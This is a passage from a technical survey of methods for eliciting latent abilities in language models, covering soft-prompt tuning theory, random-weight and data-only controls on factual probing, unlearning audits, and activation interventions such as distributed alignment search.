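where σ sets how near an example must be to count. The term −‖x‖²/2σ² is the same for every prompt vector, so it cancels when softmax normalises the scores. Hsu and Lai match the other two terms, and the answer, with three conditions:

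W₁pᵢ = xᵢ/σ²

w₂·pᵢ = −‖xᵢ‖²/2σ² + β

v·pᵢ = yᵢ

W₁ is the first k rows of W, and w₂ is the next row, which multiplies the constant 1 in the input. The vector v is the column of the value matrix that produces the output. Together, the conditions on pᵢ give k + 2 linear equations in its d entries. These have a solution whenever their rows of coefficients are linearly independent, and rows drawn from a Gaussian distribution are independent with probability 1 if d is at least k + 2. Hsu and Lai take the solution with the smallest norm.

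Adding β to every prompt score multiplies the prompt's weight relative to the input's own by e^β, so a large enough β makes the input's attention to itself negligible. The construction works for any weights varied enough to make the equations solvable.

Reducing the error requires a longer prompt and larger vectors. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the mean squared error falls with the number of prompt vectors n as n^(−2α/(2α+D)), where D is the dimension of the manifold. With α = 1 on the surface of a sphere, where D is 2, halving the error takes four times as many vectors. With D = 10 it takes 64 times as many. A longer prompt also needs a smaller σ and a larger β, so the norm of each vector grows as n^(2/(2α+D)). Extra width spreads the solution over more coordinates. With random attention weights, the part of the norm that grows with n shrinks as 1/√d. If the embedding and the output map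 are random too, it shrinks as 1/d, but the input's attention to itself becomes stronger and adds a term that grows as √d. In Hsu and Lai's experiments, the norm accordingly fell and then rose as they widened the fully random network.

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* proves its theorem using a transformer whose weights are built for the purpose. The proof rounds inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions, then constructs a transformer that can compute all of them and uses the prompt as an index to pick one. The prompt has to supply as much information as if the network had stored nothing, although this looks like elicitation because the function is in the weights. With ten possible inputs and ten possible outputs, for example, there are 10¹⁰ functions, so the index needs ten digits, exactly as many as a list of the ten answers.

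### What a prompt cannot do with given weights

Other results show limits on what prompts can do when the weights weren't chosen to suit them. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* constructs a pair of examples that no prompt can fit, using two inputs that end in the same token. In a single layer, the prompt affects that token only by mixing an extra vector into its attention output. This vector points in the same direction for both inputs, and only its share in the mix differs. The proof chooses target outputs that would require the vector to point in incompatible directions. In experiments with ten-dimensional tokens, lengthening the prompt eventually stopped helping, while a small update to the feedforward weights brought the training loss below 10⁻¹⁰. Hsu and Lai's theorem doesn't conflict with this, because in their setting the last token is the input itself, which differs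 between examples, and the network has to produce only one number.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, drop most of the assumptions behind that result and extend it to several attention heads. They also prove a limit for transformers of any depth, by counting. Suppose every vector has a norm of at most r and outputs only have to be right to within ε. A transformer can magnify a change in its input by at most some factor L, so prompts that differ very little give outputs that are practically the same. The number of prompts that matter is therefore finite, and grows exponentially with the prompt's length. The number of possible lists of answers grows exponentially with the number of answers. Once the total number of output vectors exceeds the number of prompt vectors multiplied by

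log(3Lr/ε) / log(r/3ε)

most lists are out of reach, and the share within reach shrinks exponentially. With r/ε = 100 and L = 1,000, the ratio is about 3.6, so 100 prompt vectors could fix no more than about 360 arbitrary output vectors. Even L = 10³² raises the ratio only to about 23. A related argument gives a ceiling that holds however long the prompt is.

This bound gives an evaluator limited reassurance because it applies to reproducing whole output vectors, which in a large model have thousands of entries each. To give a yes-or-no label, the model only has to score one token above another, so the theorem doesn't rule out a short prompt storing the 1,000 labels of the security flaw example.

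Some of the positive theorems are also far from practice. In *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove universality for transformers with one layer and one attention head. Meyer and colleagues calculated that, at the width of a small BERT model and with a generous error allowance, a construction from that paper would need a prompt longer than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰ to memorise two pairs of two-token sequences.

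Wang and Lin (2025), in *Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization*, prove that a transformer of constant size can memorise n input-output pairs of sequence length N with a prompt of length about √(nN), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 pairs of length 100, that is on the order of 1,000 vectors. These prompts are much shorter than those in Meyer and colleagues' result, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the prompt's length instead of only linearly. However, Meyer and colleagues fix the precision and consider a single pass through the network, while Wang and Lin's bound trades prompt length against the number of tokens the model generates.

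### What gradient descent finds

Hsu and Lai calculate their prompt from the weights of a single layer. They leave open whether anything similar works with more layers, several attention heads, feedforward steps, residual connections or layer normalisation, all of which a language model has. An evaluator who tunes a prompt on such a model has no equations to solve for the prompt and so depends on gradient descent, which can fail to find a good prompt even when one exists.

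Hsu and Lai had networks of width 256 learn a smooth function on a sphere from noisy examples, and compared their calculated prompts with prompts trained by gradient descent. When only the attention weights were random, the trained prompts improved slightly faster with length than the calculated ones. When the embedding and output map were also random, the trained prompts learned nothing meaningful, although the calculated prompts worked almost exactly as the theory predicts. Hsu and Lai attribute the failure to drawing the random weights with a variance of 1, which made the attention scores too large for gradient-based training.

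Results can be very different under other conditions. Wang and Lin report that tuned prompts did make randomly initialised transformers memorise finite datasets, that shorter prompts were enough when the data had a simple low-rank structure, and that the initialisation method affected the result. Genewein and colleagues used soft prompting to get an untrained transformer to predict an even mixture of two coins quite well, though no other method they tried that tunes only a prefix worked. No soft prompt had brought their pretrained transformer to the optimum on this same mixture. A random-weight control therefore need not be easy to beat, because training can specialise a network in ways that make prompting less effective.

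Findings on image classifiers reversed in a similar way. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018) describes attempts to make photograph classifiers recognise handwritten digits by altering only the input image. This was easy with trained networks, but with random weights only one architecture came close to the trained accuracy, and most did much worse. The paper suggests that badly scaled weights might be the cause. In *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, Englert and Lazić (2022) found that untrained networks could be reprogrammed if the batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations inside the network, started from suitable values. They also prove that random two-layer networks can be reprogrammed to arbitrarily high accuracy on certain binary data if the network is no wider than its input. A further proof shows that training on some datasets can make reprogramming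 fail.

The starting point of the search also matters. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) reports that, with little data, prefixes that started at random values gave low and very variable performance. Starting from the model's activations on real words helped a great deal, even with irrelevant words such as "elephant". This is presumably because the search then starts in a region that the trained model already handles well. An untrained copy has no such region, so giving both models the same word-based start may still help only one of them. *Investigating the Effectiveness of HyperTuning via Gisting* (2024) reports that generating the prefix with a small auxiliary network during training gave better results than adjusting the prefix's numbers directly, whatever values the direct search started from. Once training ends, the auxiliary network only outputs a fixed prefix, which the direct search could in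 principle have found.

An evaluator can therefore infer less when tuning fails on an untrained model. The tuned prefix that reached only 13% on a random GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting* may have failed because random layers can't tag words, or because noise or poor scaling kept the optimiser from finding a better prefix. The same ambiguity affects random-model controls for prompts that ask for facts. An evaluator can reduce it by testing the untrained model on a task that a prompt should be able to teach it, such as a small table of arbitrary answers of the kind Wang and Lin used. If tuning fails on the table too, the problem may well lie in the initialisation or the search, and the evaluator should fix that before treating the control's low score as evidence of latent ability in the trained model.

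## Do optimised soft prompts recall facts or learn them?

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, were the first to fully transfer probing controls to soft prompts. They studied BERT, which fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, mostly in a version with 110 million weights. BERT is now outdated as a language model, but the problem they found can affect any prompt that an optimiser fits to examples.

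### LAMA and OptiPrompt

Their test was LAMA, a benchmark of facts that Petroni and colleagues released in 2019. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence). The part they used has 41 relations from the public database Wikidata, with up to 1,000 facts for each and a hand-written template such as "Dante was born in ___". BERT gets a fact right if it ranks the object above every other word in a fixed vocabulary. Petroni and colleagues regarded the score as a lower bound on BERT's factual knowledge, because a better template might elicit more of it.

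Other researchers then used extra Wikidata facts to search for better templates. AutoPrompt, from 2020, puts five ordinary tokens between the subject and the blank. It replaces them one at a time, using gradients to pick the token that should most raise the probability of the right answers. OptiPrompt, which Zhong and colleagues introduced, fits a soft prompt to each relation by minimising the average of −log P(object | subject, prompt) over the relation's training facts. Each relation had 800 training facts and 200 validation facts, none of them in LAMA. A five-vector prompt has 3,840 adjustable numbers per relation. The best version used the layout of the hand-written template and started the search from the embeddings of the template's words.

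On LAMA, the hand-written templates scored 31.1%, AutoPrompt 42.2% and OptiPrompt 48.6%. If a prompt's score were still a lower bound on the share of LAMA facts stored in BERT, OptiPrompt's result would mean that BERT stores at least 6.4 percentage points more of them than AutoPrompt retrieved.

### What the training facts give away

That reading assumes that facts about some people don't help predict facts about others. For example, learning that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born. Zhong and colleagues tested this assumption with two simple models that used only the training facts and no language model.

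The first, a class prior, always gives the most common object for the relation. It works because some relations are lopsided. In LAMA, the answer is French for 60% of the native-language questions and Antarctica for 72% of the continent questions. The second, a naive Bayes classifier, also counts which words in a subject's name go with which objects. It learned that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. On the membership relation, the class prior scored 2.2% and naive Bayes scored 59.6%.

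| Method | One-to-one relations (%) | Many-to-one (%) | Many-to-many (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class prior, no language model | 0.2 | 23.2 | 11.0 | 17.3 |
| Naive Bayes, no language model | 0.3 | 28.6 | 21.8 | 24.6 |
| Hand-written template | 68.0 | 32.4 | 24.7 | 31.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 58.0 | 46.5 | 34.0 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 59.6 | 54.1 | 40.1 | 48.6 |

The one-to-one relations give the clearest evidence. They link countries or regions with their capitals, so no answer is common enough to be worth guessing, and the training facts were nearly useless to the simple models. On these relations, the optimised prompts did worse than the hand-written ones, as one would expect if much of their advantage elsewhere came from the training facts. But there are only two such relations, and Zhong and colleagues suggest another explanation, that few prompts bring out capitals well and the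 search has trouble finding them.

### Two random controls

The simple models show that the training facts contain usable patterns, but not whether a prompt can exploit them. To test this, Zhong and colleagues optimised prompts on two altered copies of BERT. In the first, they reset every weight to a random value. They compare this to a control function because it removes what the representation encoded. In the second, they reset only the word embeddings and the output layer that shares their values. They liken this to a control task, although the labels are unchanged. This reset erases what BERT had learned about individual words but keeps its trained layers, and the training facts still contain the patterns linking names to answers.

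They also fine-tuned both copies on the training facts, to estimate how much a more flexible method could learn. Averaged over the 41 relations, the results were:

| Method | All weights random (%) | Only embeddings random (%) | Trained BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 0.0 | 4.0 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 16.6 | 20.3 | 48.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 21.0 | 25.8 | not run on this test set |

OptiPrompt got about one fact in six right on a random network that stored no facts. Nearly all of these answers were the most common object for the relation. The main exception was the relation for the languages a person speaks, where the network answered English for some people and French for others. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the prompt had learned a link between names and languages or was producing a random mix of the two answers.

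Despite AutoPrompt's 0%, its prompts supplied some of what it appeared to find in the trained BERT. For six relations, AutoPrompt found tokens that made the trained BERT give the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. Its prompt for the position a person held was "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", and BERT then answered "bishop" for every person in the test. This scored about 27%, the share who had been bishops. AutoPrompt excluded proper nouns and the correct answers from its search to keep prompts from favouring particular answers, but "consecrated" was enough to produce "bishop".

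Musical genre shows how large the effect can be. The hand-written template scored 0.8% and AutoPrompt scored 55.3%, but AutoPrompt did so by answering "jazz" almost every time. On the genre facts that none of the data-only models could predict, it scored 0.3%. AutoPrompt's search had taught the trained network this answer but failed to teach it to the random network, presumably because the random network is harder to optimise.

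Milder forms of tuning can do the same. LPAQA, which collects paraphrases and keeps those that do best on training facts, added a single "a" to the hand-written template for positions, and the share of "bishop" answers rose from 9.5% to 50.9%.

### Easy and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA's 34,039 facts by whether the training facts were enough to predict them. A fact counted as easy if naive Bayes or either of the fine-tuned random copies got it right, and as hard otherwise.

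| Prompt | 10,546 easy facts (%) | 23,493 hard facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written template | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| LPAQA | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

Compared with the hand-written templates, AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points on the easy facts and only 2.4 on the hard ones, while OptiPrompt gained 34.1 and 8.7. Most of the improvement was therefore on facts that the prompts could have learned from the training data, but OptiPrompt's 8.7 points on the hard facts are reasonable evidence that it also elicited some knowledge the other prompts had missed. For example, only OptiPrompt placed the politician Francis Hagerup's work in Oslo. AutoPrompt answered Copenhagen, and LPAQA answered London, the most common answer in the training data.

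Zhong and colleagues warn against treating the 33.0% as pure recall. Their three models missed the hard facts, but a better learner might predict some of them from the same training data. The split between easy and hard facts also doesn't show how BERT arrived at a given answer, since a fact can be both stored in the weights and easy to guess. For example, BERT named the right manufacturer 85.5% of the time with a hand-written template not fitted to the training facts, yet most of the manufacturer facts count as easy.

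The hard score can also be too low. The split removes nearly every fact whose answer is the most common one, so a prompt that has learned to favour that answer will do badly on the rest. With OptiPrompt, for example, BERT placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica. The hand-written template beat OptiPrompt on the hard facts about musical instruments (7.5% to 1.4%) and membership (34.9% to 14.0%), so BERT evidently had some knowledge that the optimised prompt failed to elicit.

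### A trained network can be a better student

It is tempting to subtract the random network's 16.6% from the trained network's 48.6% and credit pretraining with the remaining 32 points. Suppose that each score is simply the sum of what the network recalls and what the prompt teaches it. The random network recalls nothing, so the difference is

recall + (taught to the trained network − taught to the random network)

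and it equals recall only if the prompt can teach both networks equally well. AutoPrompt taught the random network nothing and the trained one to answer "jazz". When the trained network is the better student, the subtraction counts part of the teaching as latent knowledge.

The second control gives more direct evidence of this. On memberships, OptiPrompt scored 2.2% with all weights random and 45.8% with only the embeddings random. A network with meaningless word embeddings cannot recall that Ghana's football association belongs to FIFA, so the extra 43.6 points must have come from the training facts, through layers that pretraining had made easier to steer with a prompt. On the relation that links an office or law to its territory, the score rose from 9.6% to 42.8%. Many of those answers appear in the subject's name, as in "Governor of Tasmania", and trained layers may be better at copying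 them.

Naive Bayes shows the same thing with less compute. It scored 24.6% by counting words, 8 points more than OptiPrompt scored on the random network, so the random-weight control doesn't measure everything the data could teach. Evaluators should therefore also run a data-only classifier and treat the higher of the two scores as the minimum that the training data could explain. The data could explain more than this, because a trained language model can pick up on features of a name that a word count misses, such as which country it sounds like it comes from.

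The problem also affects comparisons between models. On a slightly smaller test set, OptiPrompt scored 50.8% on BERT and 52.7% on a version with three times as many weights. Random copies of the two scored 19.9% and 19.3%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the larger model may store 1% or 2% more of the facts, since its random copy was no better at exploiting the training data. But comparing random copies can't show whether pretraining also made the larger model better at learning from that data.

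Genewein and colleagues' two-coin mixture showed that pretraining doesn't always make a network easier to teach. But their untrained transformer predicted the mixture well only up to 50 flips, the length they had tuned the prompt on, and its predictions quickly got worse after that. The pretrained transformer, with a prompt tuned to a single coin, was only slightly worse at 200 flips. How well an untrained network seems to learn can therefore depend on how closely the test resembles the tuning data.

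*Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field published two years after the BERT study, still found it unclear whether optimised prompts score higher because they leak new knowledge into the model. The survey lists a dataset, WIKI-UNI, in which every answer is equally common, so guessing the usual answer doesn't help. A prompt could still exploit patterns in names.

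### Current generative models

Little of this work has been repeated on the models that evaluators now test. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested soft prompts on a current generative model with a random-weights control, a data-only classifier and a split into easy and hard items.

*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) proposes to measure how accessible an ability is by the number of prompt vectors needed to bring it out, and tests this on small generative models with 70 million to 1.1 billion weights. It compares tuned prompts with no prompt and with prompts of other lengths. On records of chess games, a prompt of 1,024 vectors cut the loss of a 160-million-weight model from 2.40 to 0.91, but the model still struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby sensibly concludes that the model may have no significant ability to play chess, only mechanisms that the prompt could repurpose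 for things like the format of a move. A classifier fitted to the game records alone, or the same prompt on a model with random weights, would have shown how much of the improvement depended on pretraining.

In another of Nordby's tasks, the model had to repeat a fixed string that didn't appear in the surrounding text. Four soft-prompt vectors were almost enough for a one-token string, whereas a nine-token string took 64. The model could already repeat a string, but the prompt had to specify which one, so the number of vectors partly measures how much the prompt had to teach.

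Controls on larger models have come from research on memorised text. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined a way of checking whether a model has lost information that its developers tried to remove. The check assumes that removed text should be harder to elicit with a tuned soft prompt. They tested models with 7 and 8 billion weights on passages about invented writers. To reproduce the passages, Llama 2 needed an average of 2.95 soft-prompt vectors after training on them, between 3.06 and 3.40 after removal by each of seven methods, and 3.07 without any training on them. None of the differences were statistically significant. A single vector could even make a model produce 150 random characters.

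Chen and colleagues' control avoids the better-student problem because the model that has never seen the passages is a fully trained language model rather than a random one. It revealed teaching that did not show up in the comparison between models before and after removal. But they fitted a separate prompt to each passage, so the optimiser had access to the whole answer. OptiPrompt had to work for subjects it had not been tuned on, which is much harder to teach, and their result doesn't show that a few vectors could teach this.

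Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turn this kind of control into a statistical test, though for prompts made of ordinary tokens. They found a short optimised prompt that drew a famous Wayne Gretzky quotation from Llama 2 13B, which an earlier method would have accepted as proof of memorisation. Then they did the same with a remark from the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training. Their test therefore runs one fixed procedure on the text in question and on N similar texts that the model cannot have seen, and computes

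p = (1 + number of unseen texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If none of 99 unseen texts reaches the score, p is 0.01. A high p is not evidence that the model lacks the text, since another prompt might still elicit it.

An optimised prompt can also contain answers without improving scores much because of them. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a text prompt that had absorbed answers to some of its 24 training questions. The prompt raised the score on those 24 by 0.090, about as much as on new topics, and helped slightly less on the kinds of question whose answers it contained. Researchers can look for such answers in a text prompt by reading it, but they have to test a soft prompt by its effects. For facts, the approach of Cooper and colleagues would work well. Researchers would tune the prompt on one relation, then compare its accuracy on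 old facts with its accuracy on similar facts that postdate the model's training. For a skill such as finding security flaws, though, an evaluator rarely knows of a comparable model whose training left the skill out.

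## Can a learned intervention on activations impose an arbitrary mapping?

A soft prompt can contain answers because the optimiser can set its vectors to any values. An interchange intervention can also connect things that the model never connects, even though it only copies activations that the model computed on another input. This can happen when the part of the activation to copy is chosen by optimising for particular answers.

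### Swapping one direction between two sentences

Suppose a model predicts "is" after the base sentence, "The author near the senators", and "are" after the source sentence, "The authors near the senators". The experimenter runs the model on the source sentence and saves its activation at one layer and one word, such as "authors". Then they run the model on the base sentence, replace part of the activation at the same layer and position with the matching part of the saved one, and let the model finish. If it now predicts "are", the copied part was enough to make the later layers act as if the subject were plural.

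Copying the whole activation would bring along everything else about the word, so researchers often copy only its component along one direction a, a vector of length 1:

h′ = h_b + (a·h_s − a·h_b) a

Here h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and source sentences. The intervention replaces a learned one-dimensional subspace, and only the direction comes from outside the model.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a way to learn that direction. The optimiser starts from a random a, keeps the model's weights frozen, and minimises

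L(a) = −Σ log p_a(y_s | b, s)

where p_a is the probability the model gives with the swap in place, and y_s is the answer that belongs to the source sentence. The paper that introduced the method, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), reports perfect results for two relations: whether two things are equal, and whether one word entails another. On closer inspection, the representation of entailment could be broken down into representations of the individual words. A perfect score therefore didn't mean that the network stored the relation as a separate fact.

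### A control with arbitrary answers

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared DAS with other ways of choosing a on 29 grammatical tasks. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They fitted each direction on 400 examples and tested it on 100 others. To measure its effect, they used the log odds-ratio

log [ p(y_b | b) / p(y_s | b) × p_a(y_s | b, s) / p_a(y_b | b, s) ]

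where p is the model's probability without the swap and y_b is the base sentence's own answer. If "is" was nine times as likely as "are" before the swap and "are" is nine times as likely as "is" afterwards, the odds have changed by a factor of 81, and the score is 4.4. A score of 0 means no effect. For each layer, Arora and colleagues took the position in the sentence with the largest effect, and then averaged over layers and tasks.

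*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended DAS to learn how many dimensions to swap, but this version also had substantial effects on a randomly initialised model and with irrelevant answers. This gave Arora and colleagues reason to distrust large effects, so they adapted the control tasks used in probing research. They kept the sentences and their grouping but replaced the two correct continuations with "dog" and "give". In the gender task, for example, the intervention had to make the model output "dog" instead of "he" and "give" instead of "she". They then subtracted the control effect from the real one to get a selectivity score for interventions.

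| Model | DAS, effect | Linear probe, effect | Difference of averages, effect | DAS, selectivity | Linear probe, selectivity | Difference of averages, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14m | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| Pythia-160m | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| Pythia-1b | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

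On Pythia-1b, DAS scored 10.74 on a logarithmic scale, which means it changed the odds by a factor of about 46,000. A direction taken from a linear probe scored 3.66, a factor of about 39. But the probe was more selective, at 4.24 compared with 3.34 for DAS. It was also more selective than DAS on every other model with at least 160 million weights. On the three largest models, DAS was also less selective than a simple difference of averages.

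Arora and colleagues subtracted the control score at each layer and position before picking the best position, so the selectivity column isn't the effect column minus a single control score. The two columns still imply that, at the positions where DAS worked best on the real tasks, its average control effect must have been at least 10.74 − 3.34 = 7.40, twice the probe's effect on the real tasks. DAS could therefore achieve most of its effect even with "dog" and "give" in place of "is" and "are".

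The reversal means the size of an effect mostly reflects how well a method can force an output, whether or not the model connects that output with the input. DAS still has some use, since its selectivity is well above zero and, in two detailed case studies, it largely agreed with the probe about which words mattered at each layer. But in those cases it also found effects before the model was trained.

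DAS and the probe both produce one vector of the same length, so the number of parameters doesn't explain the gap. Arora and colleagues attribute much of DAS's advantage to its access to the model's outputs during fitting. A probe only learns to tell two groups of sentences apart, and renaming the answers leaves the groups unchanged, so it cannot learn the control. Its selectivity is higher than its effect, so its direction must sometimes have pushed "dog" and "give" the wrong way. The probe's 4.24 is therefore good evidence that its direction affects the right words specifically, but it doesn't measure how much a probe could learn.

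This control is also milder than Hewitt and Liang's, which gave every word a random label. In CausalGym the outputs are arbitrary, but the intervention can still rely on a real difference between the sentences, such as gender or number. A more flexible intervention can work without such a difference.

### Any algorithm, any network

DAS can swap more than one direction. In the general form that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) sets out, an invertible function turns the activation into a new list of coordinates. Separate blocks of coordinates hold separate variables, and one block holds everything else. The experimenter swaps a block and converts the result back:

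h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h_b), φ(h_s)))

The function φ is the alignment map. In most studies it is a rotation, which keeps all lengths and angles the same.

Researchers use these swaps to test whether a network follows an algorithm, a short series of steps with intermediate variables. They change a variable in the algorithm, swap the matching block in the network, and check whether the two give the same answer. The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy. A perfect score on every variable indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect on the algorithm and the network, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025).

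Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that such a score means nothing if φ can be any invertible function. In that case, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that performs it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations, at any layer. For transformers with random weights this holds with probability 1, if the numbers have unlimited precision.
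- At every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Since different inputs have different activations, the map can give each activation a code in which each coordinate alone identifies the input. There are enough codes because there are more real numbers than inputs. Any coordinate can then represent any variable that can be computed from the input, such as whether a sentence's subject is plural.

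Swapping one coordinate mixes the source's code with the base's code. If no ordinary input has this mixed code, the inverse map can send it to any unused activation. The mixed code also contains enough information to determine the algorithm's output, so the proof maps it to an activation that makes the network produce that output. In the example with the authors and senators, this activation would lead to "are", but the same construction could use one that leads to "dog", because the map determines the word and the network only has to turn the activation into it.

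Such a map is in effect a giant lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an optimiser can find the map or that a map fitted to some inputs will work on others.

### Perfect scores on untrained language models

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps in practice. In the indirect object identification task, a model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, recording whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Changing the variable's value should switch the answer to the other name. Guessing between the two names gives 50% accuracy.

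The experiments used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights and alignment maps made of small invertible neural networks. Each map was trained with two passes over a million swaps. On randomly initialised models of all four sizes, interchange accuracy reached 100%, although these models couldn't do the task at all. The two smallest models still couldn't do it after full training, but the maps aligned them with the algorithm too, though less accurately. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the network performs the task.

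A perfect score with the same kind of map on a trained model is therefore not evidence that the model learned the algorithm in training. However, the map needed for a perfect score got smaller as the model learned the task. Pythia-410m began to learn it around training step 3,000. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the untrained one. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and a linear map came close only on the fully trained model, roughly following the model's own accuracy.

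The training and test texts in these experiments differed but used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested on new names, even a complex map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the complex map was still perfect and a linear one did reasonably well. The maps that scored perfectly on untrained models may therefore have memorised how to handle particular names rather than imposed a general rule.

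A smaller experiment also shows that practice can fall short of the theorem. Sutter and colleagues trained a map to align a small network with an algorithm that stores a complete copy of its first input. With 1.28 million training examples, accuracy stayed near 50% even on those examples. With only 1,000, the map fitted over 99% of them. They conclude that the map was too small for the complicated function that the proof requires. A real map has limited capacity, so whether it can impose a mapping depends on how many examples it has to fit.

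### Do simpler maps restore the test?

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, and experiments on networks whose algorithm is known provide good evidence for doing so. Sutter and colleagues trained small networks to compute a logical formula in one of two equivalent ways, as "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" or as "Q and (P or R)". On the network trained to use the first, a linear map scored nearly 100% for that algorithm and about 75% for the other. On the network trained to use the second, it scored about 65% for the first. A complex map scored close to 100% for both algorithms on both networks, so its scores didn't show which one a network used.

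Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend the general approach against the theorem. Geiger helped develop DAS. They compare the theorem to an old argument in the philosophy of mind that under a loose enough mapping, almost any physical system counts as running almost any program. They accept that a claim about which algorithm a network implements is always relative to the maps one allows, but they hold that a good explanation also has to predict what the system will do on inputs not used to find the map. Linear maps have some independent support because later parts of a network can easily read information that a weighted sum can extract, and because variables found with linear maps have helped predict how models handle new versions of a task.

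An evaluator who allows only linear maps can miss an ability that the network has. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that had learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence in the vector's size. The same symbol at two positions therefore lay on the same line, and a linear map couldn't separate the two. With only linear maps, the evaluator might wrongly conclude that such a network doesn't store the sequence.

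It is unclear how often this happens in large models. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that has been shown to store a variable with causal effects non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues argue that not all representations are linear, citing findings such as numbers arranged along a helix. The lack of confirmed cases is only weakly reassuring, since most such searches have used linear maps.

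The non-linear representation dilemma is that a success with a flexible map may come from the map rather than the model, but restricting the map to be linear may itself cause a failure. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be, and they recommend deciding case by case.

### Linear maps can connect unrelated directions

A year later, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found that even linear maps can impose a rule the model doesn't follow. The one-dimensional swap above uses the same vector a to read the difference between the sentences and to write it into the activation. A general linear map can use two different vectors:

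h′ = h_b + (r·h_s − r·h_b) w, with r·w = 1

The vector r can detect one property of the input, while w changes an unrelated property of the output. The condition r·w = 1 is easy to meet. Even if the two directions are perpendicular, tilting r slightly towards w and making w longer is enough.

To demonstrate this, they invented a grammatical rule in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural verb, so "The man next to the counter" should lead to "is" and "The woman next to the counter" to "are". No competent model of English follows this rule. Yet on Pythia-1b they learned a map under which swapping the subject's gender strongly changed the number of the verb. The map was barely more flexible than a rotation, since it rotated the activation and then applied a general linear transformation to only two of the resulting coordinates.

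Rotations alone had a weaker effect, but *Parasite Features* proves that they can do the same under stricter conditions. A direction halfway between a detecting vector and a steering vector partly detects and partly steers. This is probably also how DAS learned to produce "dog" and "give".

A false positive for the gender rule does little harm because nobody would believe the rule. The second case is more worrying because the algorithm was plausible. A model doing two-digit addition might use a variable that records whether to carry a one. If the experimenter takes the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 and swaps it in while the model adds 27 and 64, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had not found this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but a search using the slightly more flexible map did.

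Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed the two dimensions they had found with the map. Accuracy on ordinary additions fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model evidently didn't need those dimensions to add. This is strong evidence but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, and the model may still represent the carry in some other way. In a further test, similar to an arbitrary control task, the same difference between carrying and not carrying could also be made to change the answer by amounts other than 10. Because a swap can add the wrong number as well as the right one, its success with the right number is weak evidence about how the model adds.

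### Why capacity belongs next to the score

An evaluator could easily make the same mistake with the security flaw. Suppose they learn a swap between flawed and safe pieces of code, and it changes the model's answer from "yes" to "no" almost every time. The swap may act on the model's knowledge of the flaw, or it may have connected a direction that detects one project's naming habits with a direction that favours "yes". In the second case, the answer could change even if the model had no knowledge of security.

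A success rate can't show whether an intervention elicited an ability or taught it unless we also know what the intervention could have imposed. Evaluators should therefore report the kind of map, the number of dimensions swapped, the number of trained parameters and the number of examples. They should also report whether the fitting process had access to the model's answers, because two methods in CausalGym used equally long vectors but differed in this access. Counting the information in bits would express some of this more exactly.

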